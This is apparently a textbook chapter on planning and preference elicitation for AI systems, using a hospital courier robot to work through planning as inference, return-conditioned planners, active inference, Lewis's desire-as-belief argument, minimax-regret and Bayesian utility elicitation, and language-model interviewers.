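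short: ln(0.85 × e⁴ + 0.15 × e⁰) ≈ 3.84

long: ln(e³·⁶) = 3.6

The robot now takes the short route, although nobody has changed the utilities or the accident record.

To see why, subtract 4 from each reward. A prompt delivery then counts as a success with probability 1, a late one with probability e⁻⁰·⁴ = 0.67 and a lost one with probability e⁻⁴ = 0.018. The short route succeeds with probability 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.018 = 0.853. If the program supposes that the robot took the short route and succeeded, the probability that it lost the sample is

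0.15 × 0.018 / 0.853 ≈ 0.003

Conditioning on success makes the program expect good luck, because a trip with bad luck would probably have failed. It therefore plans as if the risk were 0.3% instead of 15%.

Levine attributes the problem to a false assumption about control. In the calculation, the agent chooses its actions and can also change how the world responds, with a penalty that depends on how far the response departs from the true probabilities. An agent with that power would sensibly remove the worst outcomes of a risky action. A real robot can't, and Levine warns that a policy calculated this way can have disastrous results.

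The fault also makes the robot's choice depend on the scale of the utilities. If they are multiplied by 0.5 instead of 4, the short route scores 0.439 and the long route 0.45, so the robot takes the long route. If they are multiplied by 10, it takes the short route even when there is a 50% chance of losing the sample, since ln(0.5 × e¹⁰ + 0.5) is about 9.3 and the long route scores 9. The expected utilities in that case are 5 for the short route and 9 for the long route.

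### Holding the world fixed

Levine's repair allows the inference to change the agent's choices but not the world's responses. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, and V(s′) the value of the next state. Conditioning on success gives

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(V(s′))

With the transition probabilities held fixed, this becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

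The last term is the ordinary average that an MDP planner uses, so the courier's routes are again worth 3.4 and 3.6. The program looks for the closest match to the histories it would expect if it assumed success, but considers only histories that its choices could produce in the real building. Levine shows that this is a case of variational inference, which approximates a probability distribution with the best member of a restricted family.

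The repaired planner still doesn't always take the best route. Its objective is reward plus entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are, so it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). This gives 55% for the long route and 45% for the short one. Some randomness helps during learning because the program keeps trying different actions. After training, the designer can make the planner always choose the action with the higher value, or can scale up the rewards. Multiplying them by 100 makes the robot take the long route more than 99% of the time, whereas before the repair a larger scale made it more reckless.

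A program that holds the world's responses fixed still needs a way to decide what to do when it is unsure what those responses are. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reports a "clear and simple shortcoming" in the approach Levine presents and offers a more principled modification called K-learning.

### Planners that ask for a high return

Some planners learn from records of past behaviour and have no explicit model of success. The best known is the Decision Transformer, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its training data list the state, the action and the return, meaning the total reward from that point on. A neural network learns to predict the action from the state and the return. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains how to use the trained network:

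1. Choose a target return.
2. Let the network predict an action for the current state and target.
3. Carry out the action and observe the reward and the new state.
4. Subtract the reward from the target and repeat.

A low target can make the network copy mediocre behaviour, and a very high one can take it outside anything in its data.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that such a planner assumes the desired outcome will happen and asks which action usually comes next. Their simplest example has three actions, which the data contain equally often. A safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. If the designer asks for a return of 1, two-thirds of the matching records contain the safe action and one-third contain this gamble. The planner copies these proportions and averages

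2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data would not help, because the records with a return of 1 leave out every time the gamble lost.

Suppose the courier's records for the ward with L = 0.9 contain equal numbers of short and long trips, and the designer asks for a return of 1. Every trip with that return took the short route, so the robot takes it too. It would do the same even if only one short trip in a hundred had succeeded.

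Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this kind of planner can reliably reach a target if and only if knowing that a trip reached the target reveals nothing extra about how the world responded to the robot's actions. "On time" fails this condition because it reveals that the robot didn't fall. Their alternative, ESPER, groups the records so that knowing a trip's group doesn't help predict the next state. It then replaces each trip's return with its group's average and trains the planner on those averages. If the groups are "short route" and "long route", the averages are 0.85 and 0.9, so asking for 0.9 sends the robot the long way.

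Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. They used the gambling example, the game Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and the number puzzle 2048. The highest possible average score on each was 1:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
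| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are averages over only three training runs, on tasks that the researchers designed to expose the problem. Earlier tests had mostly used simulated walking robots and Atari games, in which the same actions nearly always have the same results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof by Brandfonbrener and colleagues that asking for a high return recovers the best policy only if the world is nearly deterministic, the data cover expert behaviour, and each return points to a single best action.

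Learning from successes is not always harmful. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating the actions in successful records cannot lower the success rate if the program conditions exactly on real success. The improvement may be tiny, because the imitator copies the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". In one example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and appear equally often in the records. Imitating the successes closes only 1% of the gap between the average success rate in the records and that of the best policy.

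To apply this to the courier, we have to define success so that its probability equals the utility. A prompt delivery always counts as a success, a late one counts 90% of the time and a lost one never does. The short route then succeeds 85% of the time and the long route 90%. If the records contain equal numbers of each route, 51.4% of the successes took the long route, so a robot that copies the successes takes the better route only slightly more often than before. If it repeats the process with new records each time, it needs about 40 rounds before it takes the long route ten times as often as the short one.

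Asking for a return of 1, by contrast, counts every late delivery as a failure, as the goal "on time" did. The robot then always takes the short route, and its expected utility is 0.85, below the average of 0.875 in the records it learned from. Russo warns that return thresholds can change behaviour more but may push it away from the true objective.

The same definition of success also corrects the error in planning as inference when there is only one decision. If the program picks the route with the highest probability of success, it compares 0.85 with 0.9 and chooses correctly. The exponential is needed to add up rewards over many steps.

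### Active inference

Active inference goes further than planning as inference by treating preferences as prior probabilities over observations. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it as a theory of the brain, and other researchers have used it to control robots. In the theory, an agent has a model of what it will observe. Perception changes the agent's beliefs to fit its observations, and action changes the observations to fit the model. A person's model assigns high probability to a body temperature near 37°C, so getting cold is surprising in the theory's technical sense, and putting on a coat reduces the surprise.

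To give the courier such preferences, we can make the prior probability C(o) of each outcome proportional to exp(4u), where u is its utility for the ward with L = 0.9. This gives about 0.59 for "on time", 0.40 for "late" and 0.01 for "lost". A common way to choose a plan is to minimise its expected free energy:

G(plan) = −Σ P(o | plan) ln C(o) − expected information gain

The sum measures how surprising the results would be, on average, for an agent that expected what it prefers. The information gain measures how much the agent would learn about things it can't observe directly. Here the short route reveals whether the robot would fall in the corridor that day, and the long route reveals nothing:

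| Route | Average surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.12 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Long | 0.92 | 0 | 0.92 |

Defenders of active inference can point out that the first column ranks the routes in the same order as expected utility, because −ln C(o) is a constant minus the outcome's utility on the enlarged scale. The planner also uses the true 15% risk. It keeps separate probabilities for what it predicts and what it prefers, so calling preferences "prior beliefs" does not make it overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Defenders also value having one theory for perception, action and curiosity. Many other planners need a separate bonus to make them explore, but active inference includes the reason to explore in the same formula.

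In this example, though, curiosity reverses the decision. The short route has the lower expected free energy, so the robot takes it. If falls on different days are unrelated, learning whether the robot falls today doesn't help it tomorrow. In ordinary decision theory, information that cannot change a later choice has no value. If the designer multiplies the utilities by 10 instead of 4, preferences outweigh curiosity and the robot takes the long route. A defender can reply that the scale of the utilities is meaningful here because it sets how much the agent should give up to learn something. That is coherent, but the designer must then supply a number that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms leave arbitrary.

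Critics have asked why an agent that avoids surprise would not stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing unexpected happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that creatures like us do not expect to live in dark rooms, so staying in one would be surprising. This answer builds the desire to leave into the prior. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2018 that the problem remains serious. He thought the proposed solutions within predictive models of the brain were either empirically unsupported or impossible to compute in practice.

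Researchers also dispute where the curiosity comes from mathematically. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2021), Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley argued that expected free energy is not simply the theory's basic quantity projected into the future, and found that a more natural projection discourages exploration. If they are right, the information term is a sensible design choice but does not follow from the basic principle.

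Someone building a planner may confuse the probabilities that represent predictions with those that represent preferences. A courier that used its preferences as predictions would put the chance of losing a sample at about 1%, whichever route it took. The designer can prevent this by storing predictions and preferences under different names and checking that only observations change the predictions.

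### Lewis's argument about desire and belief

A program could store desires among its beliefs in another way, as beliefs about what is good. Anyone who thinks that moral beliefs can move people to act without a separate desire may find this natural. The philosopher David Lewis examined a precise version of the idea in papers of 1988 and 1996. This version, the desire-as-belief thesis, holds that a rational person wants A exactly as much as she believes that A is good:

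V(A) = P(A is good)

Suppose V(A) measures how much an agent wants A, on a scale from 0 to 1, and A is either good or not. Lewis argued that decision theory rules out treating V(A) as the agent's degree of belief that A is good, except in trivial cases.

His argument assumes that the thesis holds both before and after the person learns something, and that "A is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. It also assumes that she responds to evidence by conditioning, which means ruling out the possibilities the evidence excludes and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The last assumption, called invariance, is that learning that A is true does not change how much she wants A, because V(A) already measures how good things would be if A were true.

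After she learns A, the thesis sets V(A) to P(A is good | A). By invariance, V(A) has not changed, so

P(A is good | A) = P(A is good)

The two propositions must therefore be independent, and must stay independent whatever else she learns. But evidence can easily make independent propositions dependent. Let A be "the robot takes the short route", and suppose that a nurse finds these four possibilities equally likely:

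| | A is good | A is not good |
|---|---|---|
| The robot takes the short route | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The robot does not take the short route | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The probability that A is good is 1/2, with or without conditioning on A. She then learns "A, or A is good". This rules out only the bottom right cell and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The probability that A is good rises to 2/3, because A is good in two of the three remaining cells. Given A, it is still 1/2. The thesis requires her to want A to degree 2/3 now and to degree 1/2 once she learns that the robot took the short route, but invariance forbids that change.

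### Replies to Lewis

Huw Price replied in 1989 that the thesis should use a conditional probability:

V(A) = P(A is good | A)

In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the nurse learns "A, or A is good", so the contradiction disappears. The change also makes sense for planning, which depends on how good an action would be if the robot took it.

In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) replaces the probability of being good with expected goodness. On this version, a rational person wants something to the degree that she expects it to be good, and goodness can have more than two levels. Broome argues that this version is consistent with decision theory, and that people on both sides of the dispute about motivation should accept it.

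In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit question whether "A is good" keeps the same meaning. On some views in ethics, what counts as good depends partly on the speaker's state of mind, much as what counts as "here" depends on where she is. If the nurse learns something that changes her state of mind, "A is good" may express a new proposition. The 2/3 would then be the probability of the old proposition, while the thesis would concern the new one.

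Richard Bradley and Christian List object to the evidence in the example, "A, or A is good", because it mixes a fact with an evaluation. They argue that the thesis is consistent with invariance if we distinguish factual propositions from evaluative ones. In the example, learning only which route the robot took leaves the probability that the short route is good at 1/2. But some plain facts, such as the news that a sample is urgent, seem to bear on what is good, so independence would still be a strong requirement.

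Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, show that invariance conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory that Lewis assumed. That theory gives a value of zero to anything a person is already certain of, so when she learns A and becomes certain of it, how much she wants it generally changes. Their result does not rescue the equation Lewis attacked, because they also refute, without assuming invariance, the versions of the thesis that allow only two levels of goodness. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, goes further and claims that Lewis's argument is unsound because it depends on an assumption that his own principles show to be false.

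These replies differ, but most give up or reinterpret part of Lewis's simple equation. The equation looks untenable as a general rule for rational agents. The broader idea that people can want things because they believe them to be good is still tenable, since Price's and Broome's versions both allow it.

### What the argument means for a program

A program can store beliefs about what people value, such as the belief that the head nurse prefers prompt samples, without contradicting Lewis's result. The result also does not refute active inference, because the prior probability of an observation is different from the probability that the observation is good.

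It is still a reason not to use the probability of "A is good" as the utility of A. Ordinary record-keeping could produce the evidence in Lewis's example. Suppose a hospital keeps a day's report only if the robot took the short route or a supervisor judged that the short route would have been good. If the four cells in the table are equally common, the short route is judged good in two-thirds of the reports kept, but in only half of those from days when the robot took it.

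Suppose an alternative route has utility 0.6 on the same scale. A program that read 2/3 from the file would choose the short route, while one that considered only the days when the robot took the short route would use 1/2 and choose the alternative. The designer should therefore calculate each action's value from what happens when the robot takes it, and record how the hospital selected the reports. A planner with a separate table of utilities still needs these checks because a selective file can also give it the wrong probabilities, although adding or deleting reports can't change how much a delay matters to the ward.

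## Asking people for their preferences

A planner that keeps beliefs and preferences in separate tables still needs somebody to fill in the second one. An engineer can estimate the chance of a fall from the accident log, but no log contains L, the utility of a late sample. The designer has to ask the staff. Decision analysts call this elicitation, and the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the outcomes, so that everyone has the same results in mind.
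2. Ask the person to rank them from best to worst.
3. Measure the utility of each outcome in between with the standard gamble.
4. Check the answers against one another.
5. Stop when more answers could not change the plan, or could not improve it enough to justify the trouble.

The first step matters because people cannot value a vague outcome. If one nurse takes "late" to mean five minutes and another takes it to mean an hour, they will give different values of L even if they mind delays equally. The ranking then shows which outcomes belong at the ends of the scale. For example, "lost" should not be at 0 if staff would rather lose a sample than have it arrive three hours late, perhaps because they would notice the loss at once and draw more blood.

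The standard gamble measures utility as von Neumann and Morgenstern defined it. The designer asks the nurse, "Would you rather have a sample that is certain to be late, or a gamble with a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 10% chance of being lost?" If she takes the gamble, the designer lowers the 90% and asks again. L is the probability at which she finds the two equally good. Her other answers give bounds on L. If she prefers the late sample to a gamble with probability p, L is above p, and if she prefers the gamble, L is below p.

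Questions about preferences in medical interviews can be hard to answer. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes an interview in which the patient imagines a health condition and a pill that either cures it or causes a painless death. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until the patient's choice changes. Some interviewers lower the probability in small steps, some alternate between high and low values, and some repeatedly halve the range. The final number depends partly on the method. Patients' answers also become less reliable as the probability approaches their point of indifference, where the procedure always ends.

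To check consistency, the designer can measure the same utility in two ways. Suppose a nurse's utilities are 1 for a sample that arrives "on time", 0.8 for "late" and 0 for "lost". If she is indifferent between a sample that is certain to be "very late" and an even chance of "late" or "lost", then "very late" should have utility 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If she gives it 0.55 when the designer compares it directly with "on time" and "lost", her answers conflict. The designer should show her both comparisons and ask which answer she would change. If she can't decide, the designer can record the range from 0.4 to 0.55 and check whether the plan changes within it.

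A full interview needs several questions for every intermediate outcome, so it soon becomes too long. A program can avoid most of these questions by working out which plan is best for the range of utilities that is still possible.

### Choosing a route before L is known

Suppose the staff have said only that L is between 0.50 and 0.95. The short route is worth 0.85 and the long route is worth L, so either could be best. The regret of a route is the utility the ward would lose by taking it when the other would have been better:

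| Route | Regret if L = 0.50 | Regret if L = 0.95 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Long | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

The minimax regret rule picks the action whose worst regret is smallest. Here it picks the short route, and the designer can promise the ward that it is at most 0.10 worse than the best route. If the staff then say that L is below 0.80, the short route has no regret and the interview can stop, even though nobody knows L exactly.

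Maximin, which looks only at each action's worst case, can choose differently from minimax regret. If the staff narrow the range to between 0.84 and 0.95, maximin takes the short route, because its worst case is 0.85 and the long route's is 0.84. Minimax regret takes the long route, because that choice could leave the ward at most 0.01 worse off than the alternative, compared with 0.10 for the short route.

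Minimax regret has a well-known flaw. Adding an option can change its choice between two others, even if nobody takes the new one. Suppose two utility functions fit a nurse's answers so far:

| Plan | Utility under the first function | Utility under the second function |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If only A and B are available, their worst regrets are 0.3 and 0.2, so the rule picks B. If C is also available, the worst regrets are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for both B and C, so the rule picks A. Leonard Savage, who introduced the rule, did not fully endorse it.

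*Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) defends minimax regret as a way for a program to handle uncertainty about its user's preferences, without claiming that the user should make her own decisions that way. It also points out that the rule guarantees a limit on how much a recommendation might lose compared with the best choice. Some clients of automated purchasing systems wanted such a limit on the money they might lose, and objected to recommendations that were good only on average. The rule's caution also matters less as the program asks questions that reduce the regret.

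### Asking only the questions that matter

With dozens of unknown utilities, the program also has to decide which one to ask about. An obvious method is to find the utility with the widest range and ask whether it is above the midpoint. Boutilier and colleagues call this "halve largest gap". In their alternative, the "current solution" method, the program considers only the option it would now recommend and the option that would make that recommendation look worst. It asks about the utility with the widest range among those that affect either option.

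They tested both methods on two realistic problems. One was renting a car described by 26 attributes, such as size, manufacturer and luggage space, with about 62 billion possible combinations. The other was buying a house, with about 48 million combinations. A program simulated the customers by drawing a random utility function for each of 45 trials per problem and answering every question correctly according to that function.

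With the current solution method, the worst possible regret on the car problem fell from 18% of the best attainable utility to under 2% after 80 questions. On the house problem, it fell from 40% to under 5% after about 120. Halving the largest gap did much worse on the car problem because it asked about cars that no agency could supply. The current solution method took 83 seconds on average to choose each car question, but stopping the calculation after five seconds made almost no difference to the results.

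Boutilier and colleagues admit that eighty questions about a rental car is still far too many for most people. They chose large problems to test the computation and think such interviews make more sense for expensive decisions. A more serious limitation is that the simulated customers never made a mistake. The program also never asks a question that could contradict an earlier answer, so a real customer's mistake would go unnoticed. If a nurse with L = 0.90 says by mistake that L is below 0.85, the program calculates a regret of zero for the short route and stops, even though the ward loses 0.05 on every trip.

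Specifying the rewards in a Markov decision process takes even more numbers, one for each action in each state. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012; first presented in 2009) applies the same approach to these rewards. A typical question is "Is the reward for this action in this state at least b?", which the designer can turn into a standard gamble. The program gives priority to rewards that are uncertain and likely to come up often, under either its current policy or the policy that would make the current one look worst.

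They tried this on 20 random problems, each with ten states and five actions, so 50 unknown rewards. The program reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average. It usually had a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50, and needed the rest to prove it. When it finished, the ranges of possible rewards still had 68% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap instead narrowed the ranges to 16%, but reduced regret more slowly.

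Their second problem, dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of those combinations. When the program used maximin to choose its policies and questions, the questions covered 68%.

People can misunderstand questions about rewards in ways these experiments do not test. A nurse may rate "the robot is at its charger" highly because a charged robot can make the next delivery. The planner already counts the value of that delivery, so her answer makes the planner count it twice. Regan and Boutilier suggest asking people to compare whole sequences of events, or summaries such as "nine prompt deliveries and one lost sample", which leave less room for this confusion.

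### What an answer is worth

Minimax regret uses only the ends of the range. A designer who has some idea which values are likely can instead use a Bayesian method, which gives each possible utility function a probability. Suppose L is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95. Its average is 0.725, so if the robot asks no questions, it should take the short route, which is worth 0.85.

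Learning L exactly would help only if it turned out to be above 0.85. The probability of that is 0.10/0.45 = 0.222. L would then average 0.90, so switching to the long route would gain 0.05. The value of learning L is therefore

0.222 × 0.05 ≈ 0.011

A single yes-or-no question can be worth as much as the exact number, or nothing, depending on where it divides the range:

| Question | Average gain |
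|---|---|
| Is L above 0.725? | 0 |
| Is L above 0.80? | 0.008 |
| Is L above 0.85? | 0.011 |
| Is L above 0.90? | 0.008 |

The midpoint question is worthless by itself. Even if the nurse says yes, L averages 0.8375, which is below 0.85, so the robot takes the short route whatever she says. Asking at 0.85 is as useful for this decision as learning L exactly, because the answer tells the robot which route is better. That question is also the easiest to explain, since it asks her to choose between the two routes the robot has.

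An average gain of 0.011 may not justify interrupting a nurse for one delivery. Over 500 similar trips, the gain totals about 5.6, on a scale where a prompt sample is worth 1 more than a lost one. The best question also depends on the risks the robot will face. If a worn floor raises the risk of a fall to 0.30, the short route is worth 0.70, so the useful question is whether L is above 0.70.

The two methods agree in the courier example because L was equally likely to be anywhere in the range. Suppose the hospital has records from ten similar wards, nine with L = 0.9 and one with L = 0.6. The average is 0.87, so a Bayesian planner takes the long route. A minimax-regret planner doesn't use the records and still takes the short one. The Bayesian choice is better if the new ward resembles the old ones, but poor records can lead the planner to the wrong route. Boutilier and colleagues stress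 that reasonable probabilities are hard to find for the utilities of a wide range of users.

Chajewska and colleagues had such records for prenatal testing, where a woman decides whether to have one of two tests for Down's syndrome and then, depending on the result, whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The riskier one is more accurate, and doctors can do it earlier. Doctors at the time commonly recommended testing to every woman over 35, although the best choice depends heavily on how a woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

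The program starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients. It finds the best strategy for the average utilities, asks the question with the highest value, updates the distribution and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from following its current advice falls below a limit. Chajewska and colleagues proved that the most valuable question about any outcome is at a point where two strategies tie, as 0.85 is for the courier, so the program has to consider only a limited number of questions.

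They had utility functions from 51 pregnant women in an earlier study. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of these and used the rest to simulate new patients. The model had 108 outcomes, but the program needed an average of only 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age. With a stricter limit on the expected loss, it needed 5.9 to 9.0:

| | Looser limit | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|
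| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions in any case | 16 | 16 |
| Average utility lost | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Greatest utility lost | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The questions were also fairly easy, because the probabilities in them were usually far from the woman's point of indifference. The program usually overestimated how much utility it was losing, so it tended not to stop too early. But although the average loss was low, the greatest loss was 0.28, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. The program also took the women's answers from their earlier interviews instead of asking them directly, so the experiment does not show whether shorter interviews produce better or worse answers.

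### Questions that are useful only together

Choosing the most valuable question at each step can make a program stop too soon. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six outcomes, which can be pictured in a ring. Two neighbouring outcomes are worth about 0.95 each to the user, and the other four are worth about 0.05 each. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one she likes. The program can choose any pair, and she then gets one of its two outcomes with equal probability. It can also choose a seventh outcome for certain, worth about 0.75.

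Before any questions, each pair is worth 0.35 on average, so the program should choose the safe outcome. Suppose it asks whether she likes outcome 6 and she says yes. Her pair is now either 5 and 6 or 6 and 1, and choosing one of these is worth

0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725

The safe outcome is still better. If she says no, four pairs remain and the safe outcome is still better. So no first question can change the decision, and a program that looks only one question ahead asks none. But two or three well-chosen questions identify her pair, which is then worth 0.95. If each question lowers the value by 0.02, the program loses at most 0.06 by asking them and gains 0.20.

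Boutilier therefore treats the whole interview as a planning problem. The hidden state is the user's utility function, and at each step the program can either ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make its final decision. His model also allows for mistaken answers. The program does most of the calculation in advance, so it can choose each question quickly during the interview. He called his results preliminary. The program relied on rough approximations, so it sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. A robot can use a similar model to decide when to interrupt its work to ask a question.

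### When answers are unreliable

A Bayesian program can allow for a nurse pressing the wrong button or misreading a percentage. Suppose L is again equally likely to be anywhere between 0.50 and 0.95, and the nurse says that it is above 0.85. If 3% of answers are wrong, the probability that L is above 0.85 rises from 22% to 90%, so the robot should take the long route. If 20% are wrong, it rises to only 53%. The long route is then worth 0.795 on average, so the robot should stay with the short one. If the nurse gives the same answer again, the probability rises to 82%, which is just enough to make the long route better.

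That calculation assumes the two mistakes would be unrelated. Asking the same question again does not help if its wording pushes the nurse towards the same answer each time.

Framing is the most familiar case. "An 85% chance that the sample arrives on time" and "a 15% chance that we lose the sample" describe the same gamble, but the second draws attention to the loss, which may make a nurse more cautious. To detect this, the designer can give some staff the first version and others the second, or give the same person both a few days apart. Stating both probabilities in every question reduces the effect. If one wording gives L = 0.70 and the other gives 0.80, the designer can leave the conflict unresolved for now, because the short route is better either way. If they give 0.80 and 0.90, the choice of route depends on the wording, and the nurse should see both versions side by side.

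An analyst can similarly test whether the order of the questions affects the answers, by starting one series at a high probability and another at a low one. Chajewska and colleagues' program reduces this effect by switching between outcomes instead of asking about one outcome until it finds the point of indifference.

People often give extra weight to a result they are sure to get, which is called the certainty effect. This would explain why many people in Allais's experiment preferred the $2,400 only when it was certain. Because the standard gamble always compares a certain outcome with a risky one, the effect tends to make utilities such as L too high.

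To detect the effect, the designer can take the certainty away. Suppose a nurse has given L = 0.9. The designer now asks her to compare two gambles:

- a 50% chance of a late sample, and otherwise a lost one
- a chance p of a prompt sample, and otherwise a lost one

By the independence axiom, she should find them equally good when p = L/2 = 0.45. If she says 0.40 instead, her answer implies L = 0.8.

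It isn't obvious which number the robot should use. If the long route is certain to make the sample late, her first answer describes the choice the robot faces, and using 0.8 would override what she said she wanted. But suppose the long route also loses one sample in ten. It is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 by her first answer and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by her second. If the short route is worth 0.77, the two answers favour different routes. Neither route now has a certain result, so the second answer is probably the better guide. The designer can explain the conflict and let her settle it. If she can't, and the value of a late sample could be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.9, the worst regret is 0.04 for the short route and 0.05 for the long one, so the wrong choice would lose little value.

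This kind of correction is possible only if the program has kept her original choices. *Reasoning About Preference Models* (Wellman, 1985) proposed storing a person's choices separately from their interpretation, so that a program could interpret them under different theories of how people choose. For example, she preferred a late sample to an 85% gamble. Inferring from this choice that L is above 0.85 assumes that she weighs probabilities as expected utility theory requires.

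### Preferences that form during the interview

All these checks assume that the person already has a preference when she is asked, but sometimes she forms it while answering. Boutilier and colleagues leave this problem aside, along with framing effects and inconsistent answers.

Suppose a man tells a financial planner that he wants to retire at 60. He is restless at work, uneasy about his health and more nervous about financial risk than he used to be. The planner describes several ways to retire at 60, and he dislikes all of them. When she asks why he chose 60, he finds he has no particular reason. His reasons for keeping his salary and benefits are much stronger. She adds that many people who retire early are restless and dissatisfied afterwards. He decides to change nothing for at least five years and to try harder to enjoy his job.

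A program that accepted "retire at 60" as a goal would have produced an efficient plan for something that, on reflection, he did not want. Measuring the goal's utility more precisely would not have helped, because 60 was arbitrary.

Two things changed in the conversation. He learned a fact about early retirees, which changed his belief about what retirement would be like. He also noticed how much his salary and benefits mattered to him. A program should record the first change among its beliefs, since better evidence could reverse it. If it records only that early retirement has a low utility, it will have no basis for asking him again when a new study finds that most early retirees are happy.

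Several habits make such changes easier to handle. The interviewer can ask the person for reasons before numbers, because a goal without a reason is likely to change. She can describe a few complete plans early and see whether he likes them. She should present important facts before the gambles, so that answers from before and after he learns them don't get mixed. She can repeat one or two of the first questions at the end. If the answers have changed, the early ones are out of date, and asking again after a few days will show whether the new ones last.

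The interviewer may also create the preference she reports. The planner in this example did not pressure the man, but a less careful one could have gotten the same decision by mentioning only the unhappy retirees. Repeating the question cannot distinguish these cases, because a person may stick to a view that somebody has talked him into. It is more informative to have another interviewer, with no stake in the result, present the evidence on both sides and then ask again.

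### Language models as interviewers

A conversation could have revealed why the man chose 60, which a fixed list of gambles could not. In 2023 Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin, Noah Goodman and Jacob Andreas proposed GATE, a method in which a language model asks people about their preferences in ordinary language. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) cites both GATE and Keeney and Raiffa's decision analysis book on multi-attribute utility.

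A language model has to learn which questions are useful. *TO-GATE* (2025) trains one by contrasting effective questions with ineffective ones and penalising the latter, and adds a second component that summarises the answers. It reports better results than earlier methods on standard elicitation tasks. However, language models also simulated the people answering the questions, and GPT-4 generated the conversations. *TO-GATE* acknowledges that real people could differ slightly from these simulations. The difference may be larger than that, because a simulated person whose preferences are fixed in advance cannot get tired and does not need to work out what she wants during the interview.

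The order of topics also affects how quickly a model finds a preference. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) tests models on a game of twenty questions, personalised answers and text summaries. In one conversation about restaurants, the user wanted to avoid spicy food but had not said so. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with general questions and discovered this sooner than Mistral 7B Instruct, which started asking about specific dishes after the first turn and then spent two turns on a narrow line of questioning. This is a single example with old models, but beginning broadly is sensible for people too. A nurse who is asked "What could go wrong with this sample?" may mention that it must stay cool, but temperature may never come up if the first question is about the odds of a late delivery.

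The interviewing model may also decide when to stop. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) presents CLIPR, a system for household tasks. In CLIPR, a language model receives a set of scenarios, such as requests in a kitchen, with possible actions but without the correct answers. It questions the user, up to a fixed number of messages, and can stop early when it judges that it has learned enough. The system then turns the user's replies into general rules.

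If the user's answers were right, a regret-based program can calculate the most she could lose when it stops asking questions, but a language model that stops because the conversation seems complete gives no such limit. A designer can test the model's decision to stop by holding back a few scenarios, asking the user what she would want in each, and comparing her answers with what the rules recommend.

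For the courier, the designer can use a language model to talk to the staff about which outcomes matter and why, where its flexibility is most useful. Fixed code can then word the gambles so that every nurse sees both the chance that a sample arrives promptly and the chance that it is lost. The code can also calculate the regret that remains after each answer. If the language model worded the gambles, small differences in wording between interviews could be mistaken for differences in preferences between wards.

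## Inferring preferences from choices

Interviews take time, and a hospital may already have records of thousands of choices by its staff. Nurses may have pressed a button to choose the short or the long route for the courier, or compared two past deliveries and marked the better one. A program can look for the utilities that best explain these choices. Since people sometimes choose differently on different days, the program also needs a model of how utilities lead to choices, including mistaken ones.

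### From choices to utility differences

The usual model comes from a method for ranking items by paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a score u. The probability that a person chooses A over B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

We recover the difference in scores from a probability by taking the logarithm of the odds. Someone who chooses A 75% of the time chooses it three times as often as B, so the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10.

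| How often the person chooses A | u(A) − u(B) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

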